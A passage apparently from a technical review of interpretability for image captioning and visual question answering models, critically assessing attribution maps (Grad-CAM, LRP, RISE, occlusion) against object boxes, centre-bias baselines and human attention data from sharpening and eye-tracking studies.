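To check the relevance assigned to words, they deleted the three earlier words most relevant to a target word and left the image unchanged. They tested only target words late in the caption, with more than 3,000 object words and 11,000 function words (such as "in" and "the") in each of two models. The target word's probability fell more often, and further, than when they deleted three random words, and the drop was largest when they used LRP to choose the words. They suggest, for example, that "field" in "A red fire hydrant sitting in the grass in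 a field" may depend on "sitting", "in" and "a".

They tested the image maps by covering the 20 most relevant patches and having the model write a new caption. Object words disappeared more often with LRP, Guided Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation than with the coarser maps. The good result for guided backpropagation is a reason for caution, because its maps barely change when a different output is explained. Covering details that matter to every word would also remove the target word, so a stricter test would check whether the other words stayed in the caption. A word may also have disappeared because the model described the same object in different words.

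Sun and colleagues also looked at hallucinated words, which name objects that aren't in the picture. They attribute some of these to sentence patterns learned in training. LRP scores differed only slightly between hallucinated and correct words, so they don't reliably show whether a particular word came from the image.

### Hiding most of the image

Researchers can also probe a captioner from outside by hiding parts of the image and recording the probability of each word. Ramanishka and colleagues used an extreme version of this on a model without attention. Their image network produces an 8 × 8 grid, and an LSTM reads its 64 vectors row by row before a second stage writes the caption. No layer weights the locations according to the text, but the model receives them one at a time, so it gets more spatial information than neuraltalk2, which receives a single vector for the whole image.

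To make a map, they remove all the vectors except one, run the model with the words of the caption held fixed, and record the probability $q_i(w)$ of word $w$ when only cell $i$ is available. They measure the information lost by using one cell in place of the whole image as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If the reference distribution puts all its probability on $w$, this reduces to

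$$\mathrm{Loss}(i, w) = -\log q_i(w)$$

The cell with the smallest loss gets the highest value on the map. For a phrase such as "a small boy", the method adds up the losses of its words. A full set of maps takes 64 runs, one for each cell, and each run covers every word in the caption.

Unlike ordinary occlusion, which tests whether a patch is necessary, this method tests whether it is sufficient, so it would mark both rackets in the tennis photograph. It should do worse with a word such as "riding", which may need both the rider and the bicycle. The method also gives the model a single vector, although the model learned from sequences of 64.

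Ramanishka and colleagues note that predictable words like "a" and "is" can also appear to have concentrated maps, because each map is stretched to run from 0 to 1. If the model gives "a" a probability between 0.90 and 0.92 whichever cell it sees, the losses range only from 0.105 to 0.083, but stretching makes that difference fill the whole scale.

The method in *RISE* hides about half the image at a time. It generates random 7 × 7 grids of visible and hidden cells, enlarges them into masks with soft edges, and shifts them by random amounts. For a caption, it runs the model on each masked image $I \odot M_i$ and records the probability $f$ of the next word $w$ given the partial sentence $s$. The value of pixel $\lambda$ is

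$$S(\lambda) \approx \frac{1}{N\,\mathbb{E}[M]}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(I \odot M_i, s, w)\,M_i(\lambda)$$

which is roughly the word's average probability over the masks that leave the pixel visible. $N$ has to be large: the paper uses 4,000 or 8,000 masks to explain classifiers.

Random masks handle redundant evidence fairly well because some of them hide both copies. If each racket in the earlier tennis example is independently visible half the time, a pixel on a racket gets a value of about 0.99 and a background pixel about 0.87. This difference is much clearer than the one from covering one racket at a time.

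*RISE* applies this to a photograph captioned "A horse and carriage on a city street", with maps for "horse", for "carriage", and for "white" as the first word of a different sentence. The map for "white" shows that the method can explain words the model didn't write. But three maps of one photograph, without scores, give little evidence of how reliably captioners locate things.

### Whole captions from a model without attention

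Selvaraju's evidence on whole captions comes from neuraltalk2, whose VGG-16 image network was fine-tuned during caption training. In one example, the Grad-CAM map highlights every kite and person in the photograph, even though they are small. In another, it highlights a pizza and a man but not the woman nearby, whom the caption doesn't mention.

The pizza photograph is the more informative of the two, because a map that highlighted anything conspicuous would probably have included the woman. Grad-CAM can separate two people only if some of the model's features respond to them differently, and neuraltalk2 apparently has such features. The woman could still have lowered the probability of "man", in which case the ReLU would have removed her from the map, as in the made-up example. Computing the map for a caption that mentions the woman would show whether the highlighting moves to her.

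To test many captions, Selvaraju used DenseCap, a model that draws boxes around regions of an image and writes a caption for each. Selvaraju took five of these captions per image, with their boxes, and fed each caption to neuraltalk2, which describes whole images and was trained without boxes. A map was then computed from the caption's log-probability. The score is the ratio of the map's mean value inside the box to its mean value outside. An earlier version of the paper showed this comparison only as a picture with three boxes.

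| Map | Ratio of inside to outside |
|---|---|
| Uniform | 1.0 |
| Guided backpropagation | 2.32 ± 0.08 |
| Grad-CAM | 3.27 ± 0.18 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 6.38 ± 0.99 |

The share of a map that falls inside a box depends on the size of the box as well as the ratio. If the box covers a fraction $f$ of the image and the ratio is $r$, that share is $rf/(rf + 1 - f)$. For a box covering a fifth of the image, the share would be 20% for a uniform map, 37% for guided backpropagation and 45% for Grad-CAM, which is still less than half.

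Guided backpropagation's score of 2.32 is a more useful baseline than 1.0. Its maps hardly depend on which output they explain, so they presumably score this high because they highlight the edges and textures of conspicuous objects and DenseCap tends to describe those objects. A good part of Grad-CAM's 3.27 could also come from highlighting whatever stands out. The rest may reflect the caption, but the two methods' maps also differ in other ways, such as coarseness.

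Guided Grad-CAM's ratio of 6.38 greatly overstates how well it locates regions. Multiplying two maps that are both stronger inside the box raises the ratio even if neither adds information to the other. For example, multiplying a map by itself turns values of 3 inside and 1 outside into 9 and 1, which triples the ratio although the map marks the same places.

A better control would be to swap the captions while keeping the photograph and the box the same. If the map for "a red umbrella" is then stronger in the umbrella's box than the map for "a wet pavement", the difference must come from the caption. The DenseCap scores don't include this comparison.

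### Pointing at single words

Selvaraju's word-level test used Show and Tell, a captioner by Vinyals and colleagues that was trained on COCO captions without fine-tuning its Inception image network. The test matched 830 words to COCO's 80 object categories, so "child", "man" and "woman" all counted as "person". For the matching words in the human-written captions of 1,000 random images, the Grad-CAM map peaked inside COCO's outline of an object of the right category 30.0% of the time.

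Selvaraju gives no chance level for this figure. A random point's expected hit rate would equal the average share of the image that the right objects cover. Always choosing the centre of the image is a stronger baseline. It scored 27.7% on COCO in the original pointing test, but that score isn't quite comparable. The original test allowed a margin around each object, which made hits easier, but it also included objects that nobody would mention in a caption. People tend to describe the large things in the middle of a photograph, so the centre could easily score above 30% on captioned objects.

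Maps for image classifiers did better on COCO. *RISE* lists scores from 37.1% to 50.7% for VGG-16 and from 30.4% to 58.4% for ResNet-50, depending on the method. Show and Tell's 30.0% is below all of these scores, although *RISE* counts any point inside an object's bounding box as a hit, which is more lenient than using outlines.

A low score needn't mean that the map is wrong. *RISE* gives the example of a classifier that recognises a car partly from the road. A map that highlights the road is then accurate but counts as a miss. Captioners may also rely on context. For one of Ramanishka and colleagues' videos, the model wrote "a woman is skating on the snow", and the map for "skating" was mostly on the snow, with little on the person. The map would have failed a pointing test, even though it located the model's evidence. Ramanishka and colleagues suggest that the focus on snow could explain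 the mistake.

Ramanishka and colleagues ran a more careful pointing test of their own, with both a random and a central baseline. They used Flickr30k Entities, a set of captioned photographs in which annotators drew boxes for the noun phrases. Their image network had learned only from ImageNet. They fed in the human-written captions and checked whether the highest point of each phrase's map fell inside its box. These are the hit rates:

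| Phrase | Random point | Centre | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 0.240 | 0.599 | 0.690 |
| People | 0.318 | 0.647 | 0.601 |
| Vehicles | 0.275 | 0.644 | 0.645 |
| Scene | 0.524 | 0.652 | 0.667 |
| Instruments | 0.179 | 0.496 | 0.458 |
| Clothing | 0.151 | 0.397 | 0.360 |
| Body parts | 0.100 | 0.201 | 0.194 |
| Other | 0.246 | 0.384 | 0.427 |
| All phrases | 0.268 | 0.492 | 0.501 |

The model does far better than pointing at random but only slightly better than pointing at the centre of the photograph. It is clearly better than the centre for animals and the "other" category, but worse for people, instruments, clothing and body parts.

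Ramanishka and colleagues suggest that animals and "other" objects tend to be away from the centre. That fits the "other" category, but the centre of the image falls on the animal almost 60% of the time, so position doesn't explain the animal results very well. Alternatively, the image network may have better features for animals, since ImageNet contains many breeds and species. Body parts and clothes are often smaller than one cell of an 8 × 8 grid, which may explain their low scores.

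Judging from example maps, Ramanishka and colleagues say that the model almost always locates humans correctly. Surprisingly, its hit rate for people is 0.601, below the 0.647 for the image centre. Some of the misses may come from captions that mention several people, because the map for "a woman" then has to highlight the right person.

They also compared their model, which has no attention layer, with soft attention by measuring the share of each map that falls inside the phrase's box. The share was 0.321 for a uniform map, 0.387 for soft attention, 0.433 for soft attention trained with the correct regions, and 0.473 for their own model. Its captions were about as good as those of the soft attention model, scoring 18.3 against 18.5 on METEOR, which measures similarity to human captions.

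This is the strongest result in favour of captioners without attention, but the measure depends on how each map is scaled. Ramanishka and colleagues subtract the lowest value in each map from every cell, which removes any constant background. If a map has a value of 3 in the box and 2 everywhere else, subtracting 2 puts all of its weight inside the box without changing how the cells rank. Soft attention weights are not adjusted this way. The test also used centre-cropped photographs and had no central baseline, although the pointing test had shown how much that baseline matters.

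Captioning models without attention do locate some of what they name, but the evidence is weaker than the example maps suggest. Their maps hit the right object much more often than chance, and for animals they clearly do better than always guessing the centre of the image. For most other phrases, it's hard to tell whether the model found the object or the map hit it only because the photographer put it in the middle. It would help to test only photographs in which two named objects are far apart, because the peak of the map would have to move when the word changes to hit both.

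## Where do people look when they answer questions about images or describe them?

Object boxes and outlines show where things are in an image, but not which ones people look at to answer a question or write a caption. To find that out, researchers have either asked people to uncover the parts of an image they need or tracked their eyes during the task.

### Sharpening a blurred image

Das and colleagues built VQA-HAT, a dataset of human attention maps, by paying online workers to sharpen blurred photographs with the mouse. Each additional pass over a spot made it sharper.

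The task had three versions. In the first, workers didn't know the answer and had to type it in. Some stopped too early. For example, when asked how many players were visible in a photograph of three, a worker might find two, answer "2" and never sharpen the third. In the second version, workers saw the correct answer and had to sharpen as little as possible while still letting someone else answer the question. The third version also showed them the original photograph, so they had to imagine what a person without it would need.

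To compare the versions, a second group of people answered the questions from the sharpened images:

| What the second group saw | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Image sharpened without knowing the answer | 75.2 |
| Image sharpened knowing the answer | 78.7 |
| Image sharpened knowing the answer and seeing the original | 71.2 |
| Original image | 80.0 |

The second version came within 1.3 points of the original image. The pay rewarded speed, which gave workers a reason to sharpen little, so they probably didn't reach this score by sharpening the whole image. But the comparison doesn't include a score for a blurred image with nothing sharpened. People can answer some questions from the blurred image or from the question alone, and those answers aren't evidence that the maps mark useful regions.

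The full dataset has maps for 58,475 of the VQA benchmark's 248,349 training question-image pairs and 1,374 of its 121,512 validation pairs. About 800 workers took part. Because workers in the second version knew the answer and were sharpening the image for someone else, these maps are best read as judgements about which regions are sufficient to answer the question, rather than records of how a person would search for the answer.

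### The first comparison with models

Das and colleagues compared the maps with the attention weights of two VQA models, the Stacked Attention Network with two attention layers (SAN-2) and the Hierarchical Co-Attention Network (HieCoAtt). HieCoAtt computes separate maps from the question's words, its phrases and the question as a whole. They also included a saliency model, which does not receive the question and predicts where people look when they view a photograph freely for three seconds.

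The table gives the mean rank correlations with the human maps, first for all the validation pairs and then without the human maps that correlate positively with a central blob:

| Map | All human maps | Without centre-correlated maps |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.000 | |
| HieCoAtt, words | 0.246 | 0.062 |
| SAN-2 | 0.249 | 0.038 |
| HieCoAtt, phrases | 0.256 | 0.048 |
| HieCoAtt, whole question | 0.264 | 0.114 |
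| Central blob | 0.458 | |
| Saliency model | 0.497 | −0.063 |
| Another person | 0.623 | |

Das and colleagues conclude that the models don't seem to attend to the same regions as people. They add that the attention of the more accurate model, HieCoAtt, was slightly closer to people's than that of SAN-2, though two models are too few to establish a trend.

The agreement between people, 0.623, is a more realistic upper limit than 1, partly because of how the score handles ties. Suppose a worker sharpens a fraction $p$ of the image and leaves the rest equally blurred, so that only the random tie-breaking puts the blurred cells in order. Even a map that ranks the sharpened cells perfectly, and above all the others, then has an expected correlation of only

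$$1 - (1-p)^3$$

which is 0.49 if the worker sharpened a fifth of the image and 0.875 if the worker sharpened half. Questions about small things therefore have a lower ceiling than questions about the whole scene, and an average over all questions hides this difference.

### Centre bias

The central blob is the same for every image and every question, yet it agrees with people far better than any of the attention models. The saliency model owes much of its score to the centre too, since its maps correlate 0.877 with the blob. If a map $m$ and a human map $h$ have nothing in common except their relation to the centre $c$, their correlation should be about $r_{mc}\,r_{hc}$. For the saliency model, this is 0.877 × 0.458, or 0.40, which is four fifths of the 0.497 it scored. A partial correlation removes the shared part:

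$$r_{mh \cdot c} = \frac{r_{mh} - r_{mc}\,r_{hc}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{mc}^2)(1 - r_{hc}^2)}}$$

With the averages above, this gives the saliency model about 0.22, which is a rough figure because the calculation should be done image by image. Das and colleagues don't report how strongly the attention models' maps correlate with the blob, so the same estimate isn't possible for those models.

Das and colleagues suggest that the centre bias in the human maps arises partly because people wrote the questions while looking at the photographs, where the most noticeable thing is often in the middle. A model that relies on the middle may therefore be relying on the right object, but the correlation can't distinguish this from a fixed preference for the middle.

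Das and colleagues dealt with the problem by removing every human map that correlated positively with the blob. On the remaining maps, the saliency model's correlation with human attention falls below zero, while the correlations for all the attention maps stay slightly positive. Das and colleagues consider this promising because it suggests that the attention weights contain some information about the question that a saliency model lacks.

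However, this filter overcorrects. It keeps only the cases in which people sharpened places away from the centre, so any map that favours the centre will tend to score badly, and the saliency model's negative score is almost guaranteed. The reduced set is also small. Its standard errors are two to three times as large as before, which suggests that only a fifth to a ninth of the pairs remained. It's hard to say whether 0.114 is a poor score or a fairly good one without a figure for how well people agree on this set.

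A model's raw correlation with human attention maps means little without the score of a centred blob on the same maps. A correlation of 0.45 might come from a model that found the evidence for each question or from one that always favours the middle of the image.

### Tracking the eyes

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *AiR*, argue that sharpening a blurred picture after the fact may not reflect the attention of someone doing the task. To build their dataset, AiR-D, they used a headset with an eye tracker to record where 20 people looked when asked 1,422 questions about 987 photographs. Each person read the question, saw the photograph for three seconds, and then answered. The photographs were crowded, and the objects relevant to a question covered at most 4% of the image, so people had to search. They answered 77.6% of the questions correctly.

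Sood, Kögel and colleagues (2021), in *VQA-MHUG*, tracked the gaze of 49 people over both the image and the words of the question, using 3,990 pairs of questions and images. Three people viewed each pair, with no time limit. The study used questions that were hard for models and easy for people.

Gaze includes more searching, false starts and glances at whatever stands out than sharpening does, because looking takes less effort. But gaze can also miss evidence that people used, because they can see things without looking directly at them. To check how much it missed, Sood and colleagues masked 300 images so that mainly the places people had looked at remained visible. Two new participants answered 62.4% of the questions correctly from these images, compared with 63.9% for the people who saw the full images. So the regions people looked at were nearly enough to answer the questions, as the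 sharpened regions had been.

Sood and colleagues also compared their gaze maps with three other datasets, including SALICON, for which people moved a mouse freely over blurred photographs without any question to answer:

| Dataset | Method | Question asked? | Correlation with VQA-MHUG gaze | Correlation with a central fixation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-MHUG | Gaze | Yes | 0.769 (between participants) | 0.473 |
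| AiR-D | Gaze | Yes | 0.710 | 0.523 |
| SALICON | Mouse | No | 0.634 | 0.479 |
| VQA-HAT | Sharpening | Yes | 0.612 | 0.339 |

SALICON's maps match the gaze of people answering questions at least as well as VQA-HAT's do, even though SALICON's participants had no question in mind. The small difference between the two may mean nothing, because the comparisons use different images. But a map can evidently correlate above 0.6 with the gaze of people answering a question without containing any information about that question.

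Sood and colleagues also found a lower correlation between VQA-HAT and the centre than the 0.458 that Das and colleagues found. They used only the pairs that the two datasets share, and their artificial central map may have had a different shape. A central baseline from one study therefore can't simply be reused in another.

### The same picture with a different question

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Attention in Reasoning*, tested more directly how much a gaze map depends on the question by comparing maps for different questions about the same photograph. They used 299 AiR-D photographs with at least two questions each, and the maps for two different questions about one photograph had a rank correlation of 0.709.

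That is as high as the agreement between AiR-D and VQA-MHUG when both groups were asked the same question. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because pooling removes noise, and AiR-D maps pool gaze from up to 20 people while VQA-MHUG maps pool gaze from three. Still, a model whose map correlated 0.7 with human gaze could easily have ignored the question.

The correlation between gaze maps for different questions fell from 0.678 in the first second to 0.536 in the next and 0.439 in the third. Chen and colleagues explain that people first take in the scene and then turn to what the question is about. Some of the early overlap may also be centre bias, since eyes tend to start near the middle of a picture. Either way, the last second is the most informative about the evidence for a particular answer, and a map that adds up all three seconds dilutes that information.

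This suggests a stricter test, in which a model's map for a question should match people's gaze for that question better than their gaze for another question about the same photograph. The central blob and any saliency model would fail this test because their maps stay the same when the question changes.

### What the gaze data showed about VQA models

Sood and colleagues compared their gaze maps with the attention weights of five models that won or came second in the VQA challenges from 2017 to 2020. The correlations ranged from 0.509 to 0.602, above the 0.473 for a central fixation but well below the 0.769 between participants. They were also much higher than the 0.26 found in 2016, but gaze maps and sharpened maps have different ceilings and amounts of centre bias, so it isn't clear how much closer to people the models had become.

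Four of the five models spread their attention over boxes from an object detector, and among these, the more accurate models also had attention closer to human gaze. The fifth, a version of the MCAN model that used a plain grid of image features, was the most accurate, at 70.2%, but its attention was the least similar to human gaze. Boxes probably make a model's attention more similar to human gaze because they sit on objects, where people also tend to look.

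Even if human-like attention doesn't help on average, it might help with individual questions, so Sood and colleagues tested whether each model was more likely to answer correctly when its attention resembled that of people. This was true of image attention in three of the five models and of attention to the question's words in all five. The image effect was strongest in the grid version of MCAN, the model least like people overall. The researchers conclude that making text attention more human would improve accuracy, but the result doesn't establish this, because an easy, clearly worded question could make a model both more accurate and more similar to people.

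Chen and colleagues judged attention in another way, by whether it fell on the objects needed for each step of the reasoning. For the question "Is there a bag to the left of the girl that is wearing jeans?", these are the jeans, then the girl, then the bag. They rescale a map $A$ so that it has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and average the result over the box $B$ around an object:

$$\text{AiR-E}(B) = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x \in B} \frac{A(x) - \mu}{\sigma}$$

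A score of 0 means that the object gets no more attention than the average place in the image. The table gives the scores for two kinds of step, reading off an attribute such as a colour and comparing two objects:

| | Reading an attribute | Comparing objects |
|---|---|---|
| People who answered correctly | 4.17 | 2.72 |
| People who answered incorrectly | 2.03 | 1.86 |
| Soft attention over object boxes | 3.24 | 1.20 |
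| Soft attention over a grid | 0.73 | −0.11 |

People who answered correctly looked at the relevant objects more than those who answered incorrectly. Both groups' gaze was spread around the centre in nearly the same way overall, so centre bias doesn't explain the difference. Soft attention over a grid, the kind Das and colleagues tested, was barely better than a uniform map, which agrees with their result.

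Attention to the right object didn't ensure a right answer. The box-based model's attention was most accurate on steps that read an attribute, but it also gave the correct answer its lowest average score, 0.29, on those steps. On steps that join two conditions with "or", the model's attention was less accurate than people's, yet it gave the correct answer an average score of 0.81, while people were right 73% of the time. The two figures measure slightly different things, but the model could evidently answer these questions without human-like attention, perhaps because many have a yes-or-no answer that is easy to guess.

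Chen and colleagues found that the accuracy of grid-based attention had little or no relation to whether the model answered a question correctly, and concluded that these attention maps don't reflect how models reach their decisions. That conclusion is too strong, because a map that correctly shows a model relying on the background, such as the road around a car, would also score low for accuracy.

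People and models also differed in timing. Between one and two seconds in, people mostly looked at the objects for the early steps. Between two and three seconds in, those who later answered correctly moved to the objects for the later steps, while the gaze of the others became less accurate. Models that compute several attention maps in succession showed no such progression. In a stacked attention network, even the first map matched the objects of the fourth step best. This is not necessarily a fault, because a person has to find the girl before looking to her left, whereas a network has already processed every part of the picture before it computes its first attention map.

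Chen and colleagues also trained models to attend to the right objects at each step. This raised the accuracy of one model, UpDown, from 51.3% to 53.5% on a GQA test set. An earlier method that trains attention to resemble human maps lowered the accuracy to 49.0%. The gain therefore came from telling the model which objects mattered rather than from imitating people's attention.

### Gaze while describing a picture

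People captioning an image have no question to guide where they look, so they have to decide what is worth mentioning. In *Human Attention in Image Captioning* (2019), He, Tavakoli and colleagues asked five people to describe 1,000 photographs aloud, in one sentence each, while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. Their captions scored as well as written captions from an earlier dataset, so speaking didn't seem to distract them.

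Gaze was more spread out when people described photographs than in earlier recordings of people freely viewing the same ones, partly because describing took 6.8 seconds on average and free viewing lasted three. People looked at 96% of the objects they mentioned, but mentioned only 44% of the objects they looked at. They spent an average of 1.68 seconds on a mentioned object and 0.52 seconds on an unmentioned one. A gaze map for a caption therefore covers almost everything in the sentence and much that was left out, although the time spent on an object gives some indication of whether it was mentioned.

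He and colleagues then compared this gaze with the attention weights of the soft attention captioner of Xu and colleagues, averaged over all the words of the caption. They rescaled each map as in the AiR-E score and took its mean value at the points where people had looked. Soft attention scored 1.13, while a saliency model not trained for captioning scored 1.62. The saliency model also scored higher on a second measure designed to discount centre bias, by 0.677 to 0.622, so centre bias can't fully explain its lead.

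Averaging over the words may have put soft attention at a disadvantage, because the coverage penalty in Xu and colleagues' training flattens this average. A map for the word "dog" could be sharply focused on the dog even if the map for the whole sentence were nearly uniform. He and colleagues also compared the two sequences over time and found a large mean difference, 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. They give no corresponding figure for two people describing the same picture, who may well look at things in different orders.

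Captions were no better when the model's attention was more like people's: the correlation between caption quality and similarity to human gaze was 0.01 for the places attended to and −0.05 for the comparison over time. Yet He and colleagues improved the captioner by restricting its attention to places that a saliency model predicted people would look at. On the COCO benchmark, its score on CIDEr, a measure of similarity to human captions, rose from 0.81 to 0.907. A saliency model trained on free viewing raised the score to 0.889, so most of the gain didn't depend on how people look when they describe pictures. The new design also changed how the captioner extracted image features, which may account for some of the improvement.

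He and colleagues took the areas that people looked at most while describing a picture. They then searched the 512 feature maps in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, an image network with no attention layer, for one that responded strongly there. They found one for 78% of the areas, although the network had been trained only to classify images. This would help explain how a captioner without attention could locate what it names, because the feature maps it starts from already single out many of the places people look at. But with 512 maps to choose from, many of them near zero except at a few spots, some map might respond strongly almost anywhere. The researchers didn't run the same search on areas that nobody looked at, so it's unclear how much of the 78% is specific to human attention.

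## Do question answering models without attention look at what the question asks about?

In 2015, Zhou and colleagues argued that a VQA model can find the relevant part of a picture without an attention layer. Their additive model, iBOWIMG, treats the question as an unordered collection of words. They computed class activation maps for its answers and judged them similar to the maps of VQA models with attention. They attributed this to features from a convolutional network, which they said "already have implicit attention and selectivity" over regions of the image.

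The evidence was a few examples. The map for "texting" highlights a mobile phone, and the map for "hot dog", the answer to a question about eating, highlights the hot dog. Zhou and colleagues didn't measure how similar the maps were to attention maps or compare them with human ones. The hot dog example is also weak evidence that the question affects the map, because a plain hot dog detector would produce the same one.

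### How much the image contributes to an answer

Because iBOWIMG's scores are sums, we can check how much of an answer's score its map explains. When the model correctly answered "playing baseball" in the earlier example, 2.01 of the answer's 10.67 points came from the image, and the class activation map traces only those points. Software then stretches the map to the full range of colours, so an answer that got 0.2 points from the image could have an equally vivid map.

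The 2.01 points still decided the answer. Since "playing wii" already had 10.62 points from the words, the image must have added less than 0.05 to it. The choice depended on the difference between the image's support for the two answers, which a map for "playing baseball" alone doesn't show. A patch of grass that supported both answers equally would look important on that map without helping the model choose between them. Subtracting one answer's class activation map from the other's would show the difference, and in a linear model the result would be exact for each cell.

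The image matters much more for some kinds of question than for others. Zhou and colleagues list these accuracies, taking the first two rows from earlier baselines by the creators of the VQA benchmark:

| Input | Yes/no (%) | Number (%) | Other (%) | All (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image only | 64.01 | 0.42 | 3.77 | 28.13 |
| Question only | 75.66 | 36.70 | 27.14 | 48.09 |
| Both (iBOWIMG) | 76.55 | 35.03 | 42.62 | 55.72 |

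Adding the image raises accuracy by about 15 points on "other" questions and by less than one point on yes/no questions, but doesn't help with number questions. The models being compared were trained separately, so small differences between them mean little. The image may also change many yes/no answers without making more of them correct. Still, a region map for "yes" or "2" often explains a part of the score that did little to get the answer right.

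### Scores against human maps

In 2016, Goyal and colleagues went beyond examples and measured this on 1,374 question-image pairs. They compared maps from a VQA model without attention, which multiplies the image and question vectors, with the human sharpened-image maps from Das and colleagues. Selvaraju and colleagues later scored Grad-CAM on the same model and pairs. The table combines both sets of results with comparison values from Das and colleagues. The last column roughly converts each correlation, assuming bell-shaped distributions, into the chance that a map puts two randomly chosen cells in the same order as the human map does.

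| Map | Rank correlation with human maps | Two cells in the same order (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.000 | 50 |
| Grad-CAM, model without attention | 0.136 | 55 |
| Occlusion, model without attention | 0.173 | 56 |
| Best attention map (HieCoAtt, whole question) | 0.264 | 59 |
| Guided backpropagation, model without attention | 0.292 | 60 |
| Central blob | 0.458 | 66 |
| Another person | 0.623 | 72 |

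Goyal and colleagues describe their two results as weak positive correlations, far below the agreement between people. They conclude that such models "may sometimes be implicitly attending to relevant regions". Selvaraju and colleagues draw a much stronger conclusion from a lower score, writing that 0.136 "shows" that VQA models without attention are surprisingly good at localising the regions behind an answer.

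In the December 2016 version of their paper, Selvaraju and colleagues called the correlation of 0.136 "statistically higher than chance". That is almost certainly true, but a much weaker correlation would be too. The standard errors in Goyal's comparison are about 0.004, and if Grad-CAM's is similar, even a correlation of 0.02 would be clearly above chance. A map with that correlation would rank two cells in the same order as people do less than 51% of the time.

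#### The centre of the picture

All three maps of the attention-free model score well below the central blob, which contains no information about the image or the question. The maps' scores may therefore also come from the centre of the image. The maps could still contain some information about the image or the question, since a map can mark the right object and still rank the rest of the image badly.

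By the estimate used earlier for the saliency model, a map that shares only a preference for the centre with the human maps would score its own correlation with the blob times 0.458. The correlation with the blob needed to produce each score is therefore:

$$\frac{0.136}{0.458} \approx 0.30 \;\text{(Grad-CAM)}, \qquad \frac{0.173}{0.458} \approx 0.38 \;\text{(occlusion)}, \qquad \frac{0.292}{0.458} \approx 0.64 \;\text{(guided backpropagation)}$$

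These values are quite plausible. The saliency model's correlation with the blob was much higher, and a network that responds to conspicuous objects will often respond in the middle of a photograph. A mild preference for the centre could explain all of Grad-CAM's score. Only a strong preference could explain guided backpropagation's, but that is plausible too, because its maps mostly show the edges and textures of conspicuous things.

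Neither study reports how strongly its maps correlate with the blob, or how they score when the centre-correlated human maps are removed. The attention models' scores fell sharply on that reduced set, and it's hard to know whether a model without attention would have done better or worse.

#### Is it the model or the map?

Guided backpropagation's score of 0.292 is higher than that of any attention map Das and colleagues tested, but this does not show that the model without attention localises better. The three methods give scores from 0.136 to 0.292 for the same model, while the four attention maps, from two different models, all score between 0.246 and 0.264. The choice of method evidently affects the score more than the choice of model does. A fair comparison would apply the same method to both kinds of model. Selvaraju and colleagues computed Grad-CAM maps for HieCoAtt, one of the attention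 models, but they give only examples.

The attention-free model answered questions about as accurately as one of the attention models. *Multimodal Residual Learning for Visual QA* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2016) lists the attention-free model's accuracy as 58.16%, compared with 58.90% for the Stacked Attention Network. So at the time, an attention layer of that kind improved accuracy on the benchmark only slightly, and it didn't make a model's maps look much like people's either.

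On this model, Grad-CAM's correlation with occlusion maps was 0.60, and guided backpropagation's was 0.42. So Grad-CAM agrees better with occlusion maps but worse with human maps. If it agreed with human maps only through what it shares with occlusion maps, its correlation with them would be about 0.60 × 0.173 (the correlation between occlusion and human maps), or 0.10, which isn't far from the actual 0.136. The simplest explanation for the low scores is that Grad-CAM shows reasonably well what this model depends on, and that the model often depends on different places than people do. Guided backpropagation probably matches human maps better because people also tend to sharpen conspicuous objects.

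That interpretation depends on occlusion maps, which miss redundant evidence and can be noisy. The 0.60 also has a margin of ±0.038. If that is a standard error, it is nearly ten times the one in Goyal's comparison, so the result probably comes from far fewer images.

The ReLU could explain some of Grad-CAM's low score, but not much unless nearly all of the map's cells are zero. It sets every negative cell to zero, so those cells are tied, while the score depends on the order of all cells. If half the cells were zero, an otherwise perfect map could still reach 0.875 against a human map without ties. The coarse grid doesn't explain the low score, since VGG's last convolutional layer has about as many cells as the 14 × 14 grid used for scoring.

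#### Examples of success and failure

The examples from Selvaraju and colleagues are more mixed than their conclusion. They ran three versions of the VQA model, each with a different image network, on the question "Is the person riding the waves?" The versions with AlexNet and VGG-16 wrongly answered "no", and their maps concentrated on the person. The version with VGG-19 answered "yes", and its map covered the area around him. Asked "What is the person hitting?", the AlexNet version answered "tennis ball", but its map didn't highlight the ball. Selvaraju and colleagues take this as a sign that the model answered from context and might be risky to use in practice.

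These maps are useful because the model didn't always find what the question asked about. The same examples are evidence against a general claim that the model localises well.

Goyal and colleagues are more confident about the question's words, concluding that the model often attends to appropriate ones. They identified the word that mattered most in each question. It was most often a question word such as "what" or "how", followed by adjectives and nouns. This makes sense because removing "what" can change the kind of answer required, but the noun identifies the thing to look at. A model that reacts strongly to "what color" and weakly to "hydrant" could often be right by giving the most prominent colour in the picture.

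They also counted how often covering a patch changed the model's answer. Using this count, they could predict with 72% accuracy whether the original answer was correct. Always predicting success would be right about 58% of the time, which is roughly the model's accuracy, so the occlusion maps contain some information about when the model will fail. This doesn't show that the sensitive patches are the ones a person would need.

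### What the model can do with the question

How well a model without attention could localise what a question asks about depends on how it combines the question with the image. iBOWIMG adds the question's contribution to the image's, so two questions about the same image that have the same answer get the same class activation map, as with "red" for the car and the hydrant earlier.

The online demo by Zhou and colleagues shows the same thing in numbers. For one photograph, they asked "what are people doing" and "where is the place", and the model answered "flying kites" and "field". The image contributed the same points to each answer for both questions, with the most going to "baseball" (4.74), "batting" (4.44) and "glove" (4.12). None of these could answer the second question, but the model still gave a sensible answer because the question's words added many points to places such as "field".

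Maps based on probabilities, like Goyal's, can make this harder to notice. The probability of "kite" depends on the other possible answers, and the question determines which of those are likely. For "What is in the sky?", the main alternatives might be "bird" and "plane". For "What is the boy holding?", they might be "phone" and "bat". The map for "kite" would then change between the two questions even in an additive model, because the features that distinguish a kite from a bird are different from those that distinguish it from a phone. So a map can change with the question even if the model hasn't connected the question to a region.

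#### Multiplying instead of adding

The model that Goyal and Selvaraju examined takes its image vector from VGG's last hidden layer. According to *VQA* (2015), which describes the design, the model first rescales these 4,096 numbers so that the vector has length 1. A fully connected layer then reduces them to 1,024 entries, and the model multiplies each entry $v_d$ by the matching entry $q_d$ of the question vector. With $z_d = q_d v_d$, the gradient of an answer's score with respect to one cell of a feature map is

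$$\frac{\partial y^a}{\partial A^k_{ij}} = \sum_d \frac{\partial y^a}{\partial z_d}\; q_d\; \frac{\partial v_d}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

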